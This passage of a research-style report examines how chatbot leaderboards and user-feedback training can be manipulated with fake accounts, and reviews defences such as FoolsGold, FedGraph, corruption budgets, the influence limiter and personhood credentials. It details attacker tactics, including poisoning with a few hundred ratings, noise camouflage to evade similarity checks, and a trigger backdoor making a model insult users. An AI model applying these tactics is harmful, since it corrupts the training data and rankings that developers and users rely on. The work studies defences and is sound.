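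Honest votes cast at the same time did little to reduce the effect. Adding 100,000 of them to the 20,000 dishonest votes reduced the attacks' average gain by about one place. But this was a weak test of dilution, because the honest votes increased the leaderboard's total by only about 7%.

Min and colleagues then tried three defences. The first suspends users who give the same response many times in a row, such as declaring a tie or declining to vote, and discards their next 200 votes. It removed 80% of the gain made by an attacker who voted only when his chosen model appeared, even when the site waited for 100 identical responses before suspending a user. This result depends on accounts staying active long enough to trigger the rule. If every account stops after 100 actions, the site has no later votes to discard.

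The second defence was the test from Huang, Nasr and colleagues that compares votes with normal voting. It caught attackers who voted at random on other models, and it also caught one of the two more efficient attacks. When that attacker mixed in some ordinary votes, detection fell to 20%, while the attack kept more than 85% of its effect. The test had difficulty with the other efficient attack even without ordinary votes mixed in.

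The third defence doesn't depend on accounts at all. It calculates each model's chance of winning from past votes and discards a vote for the weaker model if the stronger one's chance was above a threshold. The table shows how many places the chosen models gained on average from 20,000 dishonest votes:

| Threshold | Attacker votes only for the chosen model | Attacker uses every comparison |
|---|---|---|
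| No filter | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 6 |

Even the strictest filter left more than half the gain. It would also discard many honest votes. If honest users prefer one model to another by 75% to 25%, a threshold of 0.7 removes every vote for the less popular model, and the other's recorded win rate becomes 100%.

### Larger leaderboards and forged votes

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of dishonest votes needed to move a model up a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. On a set of about 100,000 Arena votes, many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, or 20 accounts casting 100 votes each. If the same share applied to Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over five million votes, the attack would need up to 100,000 votes and 1,000 accounts.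 Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, would be much easier to manipulate.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified logins, limits on viewing many comparisons without voting, and checks for users whose votes always help the same model. They acknowledge that dishonest votes are still hard to detect when they are spread across a group of users. Even if every vote is sincere, a ranking can shift when many of the prompts come from an area where one model is unusually strong. Tests for dishonest votes would not detect this, so the team suggests grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

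Another approach is to calculate how many forged votes a result could withstand, without trying to find them. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, do this by imagining a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the leading model in every comparison with its rival. In the simplest version, the gambler's money K is multiplied by 1 + λ/2 after each win and by 1 − λ/2 after each loss, where λ is the size of the bet. A tie changes nothing. The number of forged votes the lead can withstand is then:

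B = ln(α·K) / ln(1 + λ/2), rounded down

Here α is the permitted chance of error. Suppose a model has won 600 of 1,000 comparisons with its rival, λ is 0.2 and α is 5%. The logarithm of K is about 15.0, which gives a B of 126. The site can state, with at most a 5% risk of error, that the model has had a real advantage unless more than 126 of the votes were forged. The number of accounts the attacker uses makes no difference, because the formula counts only votes. If the attacker could change other people's votes after seeing them, each change would do about twice as much damage, so the conclusion would hold against only about half as many altered votes.

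On 1.8 million Arena votes, clearly separated pairs of models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while the closest of the four pairs that Khosravi and Huo followed over time could withstand about 200. These counts are for votes on a single pair, and an attacker can't choose which pair he sees, so he would need many more interactions. In a simulated attack with 400 forged votes, the standard statistical method always ended up confirming a false order, while the new method did so about 1% of the time.

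This method shows the site when a lead is too small to trust, but it doesn't remove any forged votes. That is useful for a ranking because the site can call the result a tie. A developer who trains on feedback could apply the same idea by training on a new claim only once the ratings in its favour would still outweigh the others if, say, 250 of them were forged. This would delay training on obscure topics, where honest ratings are scarce.

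### Why 250 ratings need only three accounts

Feedback poisoning can require far fewer actions than an attack on a large leaderboard. In the tests by Hilel and colleagues, 250 hostile ratings were enough to make a small model favour a false headline. The table compares this with the attack on Arena's first place:

| | Arena, 2nd place to 1st | Feedback poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Actions needed | 45,000 | 250 |
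| Accounts at 100 actions each | 450 | 3 |
| Accounts at 10 actions each | 4,500 | 25 |
| Accounts at 1 action each | 45,000 | 250 |

Even with the strictest limit, one rating per account, the poisoner would need only 250 accounts. That is fewer than the leaderboard attacker needs when each account can take 100 actions. The limit would also discard most of the feedback from honest people who rate often.

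Some of the other costs disappear too. A chatbot's users know which product they are rating, so a poisoner doesn't need the $440 of preparation, and a new prompt doesn't cost him $2.20. At 100 ratings per account, making each account a dollar more expensive adds $3 to his bill, and a one-cent CAPTCHA adds $2.50. The tests for dishonest voters also have little data to use. If he used 25 accounts, each would have only ten ratings, and after ten ratings the test against normal voting would catch about 5% of random voters. The altered-ranking test has no direct equivalent, since chatbot developers don't publish a ranking that a poisoner could copy.

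Honest data also affects the two attacks differently. The number of votes needed to move a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its size, but adding honest ratings gave much weaker protection in Hilel and colleagues' experiments. So a chatbot's popularity doesn't necessarily make it as safe as a large leaderboard.

The attacker would need more than 250 actions if he had to try several times to get an answer worth rating, or if the developer trained on only a sample of the ratings. If the developer used a random tenth, the attacker would need about 2,500 ratings, or 25 accounts at 100 ratings each. Limiting each account to ten ratings would raise that to 250 accounts. Rate limits therefore work best when combined with other defences, because their effects multiply.

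A chatbot's developer can also set a much lower limit on ratings than on messages. Users rate answers so rarely that limiting each account to five ratings per training round would probably affect few of them. This limit would cap the influence of a single very active account, which a trust weight alone doesn't do.

When a few hundred ratings are enough for an attack, however, a rate limit can't make it expensive unless each account is also expensive. If accounts cost $10 each, an attacker who needed 250 ratings would spend $30 on accounts under a limit of 100 ratings per account, and $2,500 under a limit of one. Either sum would be small for a company or government that wanted a popular chatbot to repeat a false claim.

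## Down-weighting contributors whose training updates look alike

An attacker who divides 250 hostile ratings among 25 accounts leaves little evidence in any one of them, but all 25 serve the same purpose. The FoolsGold method compares accounts with each other and reduces the weight of those that push a model in the same direction. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed it for federated learning, where many devices each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send a central server only their proposed changes. The server averages these changes without seeing the data.

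FoolsGold relies on honest people having different data, which makes their updates point in different directions, while accounts working towards one goal send updates that point the same way. The webmail researchers used a similar idea when they grouped hijacked accounts by the messages those accounts voted for. FoolsGold instead compares the accounts' effects on the model, so they don't need to have rated the same items.

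### From similar updates to a weight

The server first adds up all the updates an account has sent so far. A single update is noisy because it comes from a small random batch of data, but much of the noise cancels out in the total, H. The server then calculates the cosine similarity between every two accounts:

similarity(i, j) = (Hᵢ · Hⱼ) / (|Hᵢ| × |Hⱼ|)

The result is 1 if the two totals point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores the size of the updates, so an attacker can't hide by making some of them larger. The server can also restrict the comparison to the parameters that most affect the model's output.

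The next step, called pardoning, protects honest accounts that happen to resemble an attacker's. Let v be an account's highest similarity to any other account. When the server scores account i against an account j with a higher v, it multiplies their similarity by vᵢ/vⱼ. An attacker's accounts usually resemble each other more than any honest account resembles them, so pardoning mostly helps the honest ones.

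The server takes each account's highest remaining similarity, s, and turns it into a weight:

a = (1 − s) / (the largest 1 − s of any account)

weight = κ·( ln[a/(1 − a)] + 0.5 ), limited to between 0 and 1

When κ is 1, as the team set it, an account gets no weight if a is below 0.38 and full weight if a is above 0.62. The paper's appendix gives a zero-weight threshold that changes with κ, but under the formula the threshold is 0.38 for every κ.

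Suppose accounts A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and an honest account C has a similarity of 0.5 to A and 0.4 to B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| After pardoning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| a | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Weight | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a fourth account resembled nobody, C would still get full weight, but without pardoning, C would get only half. The logarithm matters most when there are many attackers. If the server used a itself as the weight, 990 accounts like A would together have nearly as much weight as 70 honest ones.

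### Ten honest accounts against 990

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, face photographs, network traffic records and Amazon reviews. In the main digit test, ten honest accounts each held all the images of one digit, and attackers joined with images of 1s labelled as 7s. Without a defence, one attacking account made the final model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two raised this to 96.2% because they outnumbered the only honest account with real 1s.

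With FoolsGold in place, an attack by five accounts succeeded at most 2% of the time for any pair of digits. The defence also worked with 990 attacking accounts and only ten honest ones. Multi-Krum, an earlier defence that discards the updates farthest from the others, failed once attackers made up more than a third of the accounts, even though the team had configured it for the expected number of attackers.

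These results come from the main experiments, which ran FoolsGold without its accumulated history or parameter filter. In a separate test with noisier updates, FoolsGold stopped the attack only when it used the history.

### Lone attackers and deliberate variation

A lone attacker has no accomplice whose updates resemble his, so FoolsGold has no basis for down-weighting him. It may even penalise an honest account instead, as it did in the network traffic test. In another digit test, a single attacker added a white pixel to his images and labelled them all as 7s. The attack failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model missed many real 7s. FoolsGold had probably down-weighted the honest contributor who held the 7s because their updates resembled the attacker's. When FoolsGold was combined with Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker, Multi-Krum stopped a lone attacker and FoolsGold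 stopped a group of five.

Attackers with several accounts can vary their updates on purpose. If a is the harmful update and ζ is unrelated noise, one account can send a + ζ and another a − ζ. The noise cancels when the server adds the updates together, so the harm is unchanged. If ζ is at right angles to a, the similarity between the two accounts is:

(|a|² − |ζ|²) / (|a|² + |ζ|²)

Noise half as large as the harmful update lowers the similarity between the attackers' updates from 1 to 0.6, and noise of equal size lowers it to 0. This attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared every parameter. It failed when FoolsGold compared only the most important parameters, fewer than 10% of the total, because the attackers had hidden the noise in parameters that barely affected the output. When FoolsGold compared only 1% of the parameters, updates from honest accounts also began to look alike, and accuracy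 fell.

Attackers can also measure the similarity between their own accounts and send harmful updates only when it is below a set threshold. FoolsGold caught them when the threshold was above 0.27. With a threshold of 0.01 they could succeed, but they needed at least ten accounts for every honest account that opposed them.

The conference version, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), describes FoolsGold more narrowly, as a defence against cloned accounts that stay in the system. Fung and colleagues point out that accounts could leave and rejoin to stop the server from linking their activity across sessions. This account rotation would erase the history that FoolsGold uses to detect similar updates despite noise.

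### When honest contributors are the ones who look alike

FoolsGold measures each account against all the others, so the least similar account always gets full weight. Suppose three accounts are honest, with a similarity of 0.9 between A and B and 0.7 between C and each of them. The formula gives C full weight and A and B none. If all three pairs had a similarity of 0.9, all three accounts would get full weight.

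Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, simulated ten hospitals jointly training a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Fake hospitals that all sent the same random update got zero weight, even when they made up 60% of the participants. The model's AUC was 0.888, almost the same as without an attack.

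The team then added independent noise to each fake hospital's update, which lowered the similarity between the fake updates to about 0.5. The honest hospitals' updates were now more alike than the fake ones, because the honest hospitals were all learning from similar medical patterns. Five fake hospitals began with a third of the total weight and had all of it 16 rounds later. The AUC fell to 0.464, slightly worse than guessing. Less noise, which left the similarity above 0.9, did not help the attackers.

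FoolsGold also did poorly in a broad comparison of 17 defences against 15 attacks by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*. The figures below are averages for attacks on digit recognition that used corrupted training data:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 89.6% |
| FoolsGold | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 94.2% |

FLTrust compares each update with one that the server calculates from a small set of trusted data, so contributors don't lose weight for resembling each other. Poor tuning may explain part of FoolsGold's result, because Zhang and colleagues found that its settings did not adapt well to new data. Runtime errors also left FoolsGold with no results for one group of attacks on colour photographs.

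### Mixed results on language models

Two studies of language models reached opposite conclusions about similarity. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) tested FoolsGold on Llama2-7B, with seven honest contributors training on real chatbot conversations and three attackers training on harmful answers. Without a defence, the attack cut the model's safety score from 66 to 26. With FoolsGold, the score was 25. In a related test, the attackers' updates formed no visible cluster.

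FoolsGold had little to compare because the server picked three of the ten contributors at random in each round, so about 82% of rounds included at most one attacker. The team got a much better result by training the finished model after the attack on 1,000 ordinary and safe examples written by another language model, which raised the safety score to 84.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had much more success with a newer method based on similarity. Their server links two contributors if the cosine similarity between their updates is above 0.8. It then describes each contributor's position in the network by how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between others, and how close it is to everyone else. The server gives zero weight to contributors whose positions don't fit the largest group.

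The team tested FedGraph on three models of about seven billion parameters, with ten contributors, up to four of them attackers. In one test, the attackers taught Llama 2 to insult users whenever a trigger appeared. FedGraph caught 95.5% of the attackers and wrongly excluded 2.33% of the honest contributors. Two older defences caught less than a quarter of the attackers and excluded about half of the honest contributors.

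Like FoolsGold, FedGraph is weak against lone attackers. It catches only 30–40% of them and excludes about 10% of honest contributors. It also relies on the largest group being honest, so it would probably fail against a hostile majority, which FoolsGold can withstand.

The quality of the trained models is also doubtful. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of text, and FedGraph's models had a perplexity of 353, as if they were choosing among 353 equally likely options. Without a defence, perplexity was about 256,000, which is worse than random guessing because it exceeds the vocabulary size of all three models. Something other than the attack probably went wrong in the training or the measurement, so the experiment is weak evidence that the defence keeps a model useful.

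The difference between the two studies may come from how specific the attackers' goal was. In *FedGraph*, the attackers shared short triggers and a fixed type of response. In the 2024 study, they shared only the broad aim of making the model answer harmful requests, and each had different examples.

### Comparing chatbot ratings across accounts

None of these studies scored chatbot users by their ratings. To do so, a developer could calculate the gradient of each rating, meaning the change that training on it would make to the model, and add up the gradients for each account. An attacker in federated learning can add noise directly to his gradients, but here he could vary them only through the conversations he had and the ratings he gave.

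In the closest experiment, also by Tertulino and colleagues, fake hospitals trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed. FoolsGold gave these hospitals less than 4% of the total weight even when they were half the participants, and the AUC stayed at 0.892. This result is encouraging for defending against accounts that reverse their votes.

Comparing the text of rated conversations would take less computation than comparing gradients, but it would match people who discuss the same subject even if they disagree. Gradients separate the two sides because, with DPO or KTO, opposite votes on the same answers push the model in exactly opposite directions, which gives a similarity of −1. Gradients should also be harder to disguise. An attacker can reword prompts to get past a filter for repeated prompts, such as Arena's, but still has to reward answers that contain the same false claim.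 A developer could use text to find possible matches, then gradients to check whether the accounts are pushing the model the same way.

Scale is a manageable problem. Even with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters, each gradient in the *FedGraph* experiments had 16.8 million numbers, or about 67 megabytes. A random projection could compress each gradient to 1,000 numbers and usually keep the cosine similarity accurate to within a few hundredths. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so the developer would need to use an approximate search for close matches instead of comparing every pair. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) addresses scale differently in federated learning, with a successor to FoolsGold that works without a central server.

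Camouflage is harder to deal with. Suppose each of an attacker's accounts submits ten ratings. The hostile ones all push in the same direction, the honest ones push in unrelated directions, and every push is equally large. With m hostile and k honest ratings per account, the similarity between two of his accounts is m²/(m² + k). If other users have little in common, FoolsGold would treat the accounts as follows:

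| Hostile ratings out of ten | Similarity | Weight | Accounts needed for 250 hostile ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 84 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 125 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 250 |

An attacker who knew the formula would use 125 accounts instead of 25 to keep full weight, so the method makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. It works best against throwaway accounts, because an account with only one rating has no other ratings to hide it among.

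The developer could get around the camouflage by comparing ratings on one topic at a time, but honest users would then look alike too. When the Federal Reserve changes interest rates, thousands of people may ask about it and give a thumbs-up to the same correct answer. FoolsGold could give nearly all of them zero weight, and full weight to someone who promoted an unusual falsehood, because it penalizes similarity even when it comes from many independent people agreeing, which is normally a reason to trust a rating.

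The original experiments hardly tested this danger, because in most of them no two honest accounts had the same kind of data. Fung and colleagues did test overlapping data, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, but they reported only the attack's success, not how much weight honest accounts lost. Such losses can matter, since average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters. The effect of filtering out raters who resemble each other could be more one-sided, because it would remove people who share an opinion.

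A gentler rule would count a group of n similar accounts as √n accounts instead of zero. The attacker's 25 accounts would count as 5, and 100 honest accounts that opposed them would count as 10. The honest side would still outweigh the attacker, but by 2:1 instead of 4:1. The rule also rewards an attacker who makes his accounts different enough to avoid being grouped.

For claims with a settled answer, a developer could instead hold back the whole group's ratings and have a trusted person check the claim those ratings support. One check might cover hundreds of ratings. If the claim is true, the ratings can go into training at full weight, so nobody loses influence for agreeing with others.

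## Limiting the influence of new accounts

Account rotation is effective against FoolsGold and most other trust scores because a new account has no record. The developer has to decide how much weight to give the account's ratings before knowing anything about its owner. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how small that weight needs to be and how much it disadvantages honest users.

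### Why honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied online communities where anyone can drop a bad reputation by registering again. In their model, strangers are paired at random each round, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

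Everyone can cooperate if people can't change their names, because others will punish a known cheat in the next round. But if new names are free, someone can cheat, register again and earn 2 points every round. This incentive disappears if established members cheat each newcomer once and the newcomer accepts it. A member who cheats and re-registers then earns 2 points followed by −1, for a total of 1, compared with 2 for two rounds of honest play.

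This disadvantages honest newcomers. If a tenth of the players are new in each round, newcomers average −0.8 points and established members average 1.1. The overall average is 0.91, compared with 1 if everybody cooperated.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation. The proof assumes a large population, free name changes, players who eventually leave, and either a few malicious players or a small chance of honest mistakes. Without malicious players or mistakes, the group could trust every newcomer and threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence. But one malicious player or one mistake would then end cooperation for everyone.

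In a system that scores feedback, a newcomer's dues are a low starting weight. Chatbot Arena's users averaged fewer than three votes each in early 2024, so many would leave before their votes reached full weight. The model also fits some attackers badly, because it assumes that most people want to keep taking part. Someone who wants to plant one false claim may not care what happens to the account afterwards, so the starting weight has to be low enough to make the first few ratings harmless.

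### Telling accounts apart without an authority

Low starting weights would matter less if the developer could tell which accounts belonged to the same person. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether members of a computer network can do this without a central authority that checks identities. Members can test each newcomer directly or accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for, and Douceur proved two limits on each method.

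A direct test requires the newcomer to do something that takes effort, such as solving a computational puzzle. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ρ people. For example, if an ordinary phone needs a minute to solve the puzzle and the attacker's server is 1,000 times faster, the attacker can open 1,000 accounts in that minute. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same time, the server can keep opening 1,000 accounts every minute, or 1.44 million a day.

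Vouching has similar problems. If ten recommendations are enough to admit someone, ten dishonest members can admit any number of fake ones. Even a single attacker with few resources can gain extra identities if members test newcomers at different times. He can present a different identity to each group of ten, so a network of 1,000 honest members could accept 100 identities from him.

Douceur concluded that a large network can't meet the conditions for keeping fake identities out. Members would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of dishonest or faulty members.

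The result doesn't prevent a chatbot's developer from checking identities, because the developer is a central authority. But puzzles and CAPTCHAs can't replace these checks, because they only increase the work needed for each account or action.

The designers of many services also rely on an outside authority without quite realizing it. Douceur's examples include systems that identify a computer by its internet address, as Arena's test for malicious users does. He warned that changing how those addresses work, even for unrelated reasons, could undermine the security of any system that depends on them.

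### Scores that treat every account alike

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman ruled out a large class of scores that might have made fake accounts useless without anyone having to identify them. They studied reputation functions, which compute scores from how far members of a network say they trust one another. A function is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of trust, so that renaming the accounts does not affect their scores. They proved that no symmetric function can always stop people from improving their rank by creating fake accounts.

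This is because an attacker can copy the entire network, creating one fake account for every real one and repeating the same statements of trust among the fakes. The copy has the same structure as the original, so the function gives the fake version of the most trusted member the same score as the real one. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem: for any symmetric function, there are cases in which even one extra account is enough to defeat it.

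The theorem covers networks of trust, so it doesn't strictly apply to scores that measure agreement between ratings. Still, latent class analysis has a similar weakness, because it can't identify which group of raters is honest without an outside assumption.

A function can avoid Cheng and Friedman's result by treating some accounts differently from the start. Cloudmark did this by giving high scores to a few hand-picked reporters. The max-flow method does it by sending trust out from a chosen starting account and limiting how much can pass through each link between accounts. An account's score is the most trust that can reach it. If trust can reach an attacker's fake accounts only through his real one, none of them can score higher than the real one.

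Max-flow protects scores better than ranks. Loiseau is right that it can't stop an attacker from improving their rank, because an attacker whose account carries trust to somebody else can cut that connection to lower the other person's score and overtake them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless lists max-flow as safe for both scores and ranks.

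Stannat and colleagues raise an objection that is more important for model training, which is that max-flow limits each fake account's score but not the total. If an attacker with a score of 0.5 creates 100 accounts behind his own, each can have a score of 0.5, for a total of 50. Training adds up the weights of all the ratings, so the total determines the attacker's influence. Stannat and colleagues propose comparing the combined score of an attacker's accounts with the score he has earned through honest work. This ratio should stay finite however many accounts he adds.

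Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, consider Cheng and Friedman's standard very strict and aim to limit the damage instead. They use a walk that starts at a random account and follows statements of trust from one account to the next. At each step, the walk has a chance, typically 15%, of restarting elsewhere. An account's reputation is the probability that the walk reaches it before the first restart.

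Under this rule, fake accounts help an attacker only if walks start at them. If all accounts are equally likely starting points and 90% are fake, links from the fakes give the attacker's main account a reputation of at least 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. If the operator gives all new accounts together only a 1% chance of being the starting point, fakes can add at most 0.01 to that account's reputation, however many there are.

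A chatbot developer could borrow the idea by capping the combined weight of all new accounts. The cap would have to be a fixed number of ratings, not a percentage, because 1% of a million ratings is 10,000, which is 40 times the 250 that shifted a small model in Hilel and colleagues' experiments. An attacker could also take up most of the capped weight with fake accounts. If 9,000 of 10,000 new accounts were fake and every account submitted one rating, honest newcomers would have a tenth of the capped weight.

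### The influence limiter

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) compares the study of reputation systems to cryptography before the modern era, when it was a patchwork of techniques with little formal understanding of their security. Christiano notes that many reputation systems depend on keeping their algorithms secret. The influence limiter (Resnick and Sami, 2007) has a proven limit on the damage attackers can do, even if they know the algorithm.

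*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a method for limiting each rater's influence in recommender systems, which predict whether a person will like a film or a book from other people's ratings. The paper compares the method to a prediction market, where a trader's profit depends on the price at the time of the trade. Each rater has a reputation R and can move the prediction only in proportion to it. After the person who received the prediction rates the item, the system checks whether each rater moved the prediction in the right direction.

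With predictions between 0 (bad) and 1 (good), the rule is:

β = min(1, R)

new prediction = (1 − β)·old prediction + β·suggested prediction

new R = R + β·(error of old prediction − error of suggested prediction)

The suggested prediction is the one the system would make if it gave the rating full influence. A prediction's error is its squared distance from the eventual outcome, so it also lies between 0 and 1. To limit the total damage from n fake accounts to c, the system starts every account at R = c/n.

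Suppose c is 1, which is the damage done by turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one, and the developer expects at most 1,000 fake accounts. Every newcomer then starts at 0.001. An honest newcomer rates a series of good items that the system puts at 0.5, and each rating suggests 0.9. The suggestion cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.01, so each item multiplies the newcomer's reputation by 1.24:

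| Good items already rated | Reputation R | Prediction moves from 0.5 to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.5004 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.503 |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 33 | 1.21 | 0.90 |

The damage limit follows from two properties. An account can lose at most β on any item, and β is never more than R, so its reputation can't fall below zero. Squared error is also convex, so a small move towards the truth reduces the error by slightly more than a proportional share of the full move would, and a small move away increases it by slightly less. An account therefore never gains more reputation than the improvement it caused, and never does more damage than the reputation it loses. Since it began with c/n, its net damage over all items is at most c/n, and n accounts together can do at most c.

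An attacker can't gain reputation overall by using one fake account to repair damage done by another, because the two effects cancel out. An account also gains nothing by repeating what the system already predicts. A person who presses thumbs-up on every answer would earn reputation only when the system had underestimated a good answer, and would lose it whenever an answer turned out to be bad.

Each extra account gives the attacker a little unearned influence, but in the example this starts at only 0.001, far below a starting score of 0.5. His total damage stays within c if he opens at most n accounts, and beyond that the limit rises in proportion to the number of accounts. With the settings above, 10,000 fake accounts could do up to 10 units of damage.

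### What the limiter discards

The low starting point wastes useful ratings. Over the first 33 items in the example, the honest newcomer reduces the total error by about 1.6, but would have reduced it by 7.9 with full influence. Someone who leaves after three ratings has almost no effect, because those ratings have a combined weight of less than 0.004.

Resnick and Sami proved that the amount of information lost per honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). Protecting against very large attacks therefore loses little information from people who keep rating. If the developer prepares for a million fake accounts instead of 1,000, the newcomer in the example reaches full influence after 65 items instead of 33.

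They also proved that no system with the same protection can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, because an account can build a perfect record by luck. If a million accounts guess at random on ten items that are equally likely to be good or bad, about 977 of them will get all ten right. An honest expert with ten correct ratings has the same record as those 977. After 20 items, only about one of the million guessers will still have a perfect record, so the expert's perfect record is much stronger evidence of skill.

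If an attacker has enough accounts that guess, some will meet the system's required track record by chance, however long it is. Resnick and Sami conclude that a system safe against an unlimited number of accounts can't be useful, because it would have to discard everything honest raters contributed. A developer therefore has to estimate how many accounts an attacker could obtain, which can't be calculated from a formula.

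### Waiting for an outcome

The limiter updates reputations only when an outcome shows who was right. In a recommender system, the person who receives a film recommendation often provides that outcome by watching the film and rating it. Some chatbot training data also has such outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests or a forecast comes true. But many other ratings express preferences about tone, length or style, which no later outcome will prove right.

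A developer could create outcomes by having trusted reviewers judge a random sample of answers. If they checked one rated answer in ten, the newcomer in the example would need about 330 ratings to reach full influence. Raters would also be judged against the reviewers' tastes. Resnick and Sami's design gives each rater a separate reputation with each person or group that receives recommendations, so someone with unusual taste can still have a strong reputation with people who share it. A developer who trains one model for everybody has only one such group, so sincere raters with minority tastes would lose reputation each time they disagreed with the reviewers.

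Measuring each rating's effect is another obstacle. A recommender can recalculate its prediction after every rating, but a developer can't retrain a language model after every thumbs-up to see what changed. A more practical approach would be to apply the limiter to a separate prediction of how trusted reviewers would judge an answer, and to use that prediction as the training label. The damage limit would then cover errors in the labels, but not the behaviour of a model trained on them.

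### Building up reputation and spending it

An attacker can rate honestly until his account has full influence, then lie about the one subject he cares about. The limiter allows this because it limits only net damage over all items, so an account that has improved many predictions can spoil others. Resnick and Sami say explicitly that they don't try to prevent damage on any single item.

In the example, the attacker reaches a reputation of 1.21 after 33 honest ratings. He then pushes a bad answer from 0.5 to 0.9. Its error rises from 0.25 to 0.81, and his reputation falls by 0.56, to 0.65. Two or three more honest ratings at full influence would pay for another lie. The table shows how many honest ratings he would need before telling 250 lies, each about a different answer and each at full influence:

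| Accounts | Lies per account | Honest ratings per account | Honest ratings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 614 | 614 |
| 25 | 10 | 54 | 1,350 |
| 250 | 1 | 33 | 8,250 |

Here, spreading the attack across accounts takes more work, because each account has to meet the requirements for new accounts separately. That is an advantage over a score based only on each account's own record. But 8,250 honest ratings aren't a serious obstacle for an organised attacker, who could have a language model produce them.

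The attacker's honest ratings must also add information the system doesn't already have. If the system already puts the good answers at 0.85 and he suggests 0.9, each rating raises his reputation by only 1.25%, and he needs about 560 of them to reach full influence. Rating easy questions is therefore a slow way to build a reputation. Unfortunately, this also slows down honest newcomers, who don't choose questions to raise their reputation.

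If nobody ever checks an answer, an attacker who rated it falsely keeps the reputation he should have lost. He can repeatedly tell the same kind of lie about an obscure company or a recent event, where reviewers are unlikely to check. Resnick and Sami list this sort of selective rating among the problems for later work. A developer could prevent it by holding back ratings until somebody has checked the answer, but then most of the feedback would never reach training.

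The damage limit also covers only the immediate change in a prediction. A false rating can mislead the system about later items too, and Resnick and Sami leave these delayed effects as an open question. They consider the danger greater in recommender systems than in markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can work out how his rating will affect future predictions. Feedback poisoning works almost entirely through delayed effects, since the attacker wants to change the model's future answers.

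### One account per person

If each person could have only one account, there would be less need to limit newcomers' influence. Charging for accounts helps by discouraging people from opening several. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee lets a community trust newcomers immediately, but it excludes people who would gain little from joining or can't afford to pay. A slow registration process has a similar effect, but it also wastes everyone's time.

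*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate fake accounts completely. An authority has to ensure that each person receives exactly one certificate, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check. It also has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

Certification doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which use standard encryption to give each person one unchangeable pseudonym in each community, so that their records in different communities can't be linked. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed handing out such pseudonyms at in-person social events called "pseudonym parties". If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can collect two pseudonyms, which satisfies Douceur's requirement to test everyone at once.

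In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues revived the idea in response to AI systems that can pass for people online. They proposed personhood credentials, which let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The credential produces a different pseudonym for each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link these pseudonyms to track the person. If there are several issuers, a person may hold several credentials, so they could have a few accounts on a website instead of only one.

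The best-known deployment is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Since 2023 it has issued digital IDs to people who let a device scan their irises, and in 2025 the dating app Tinder began testing these IDs in Japan. The scans have alarmed regulators, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered the project to temporarily stop collecting data there.

With a lasting pseudonym, a chatbot's developer can keep a user's rating history without knowing their name. This would restore the link that Anthropic removes when it separates feedback from a user's ID. The developer could require a credential only from people who want their ratings to count in training and let everyone else use the chatbot anonymously. But many people would refuse to have their eyes scanned or show a passport to rate responses, and those who agreed might not be typical of all users.

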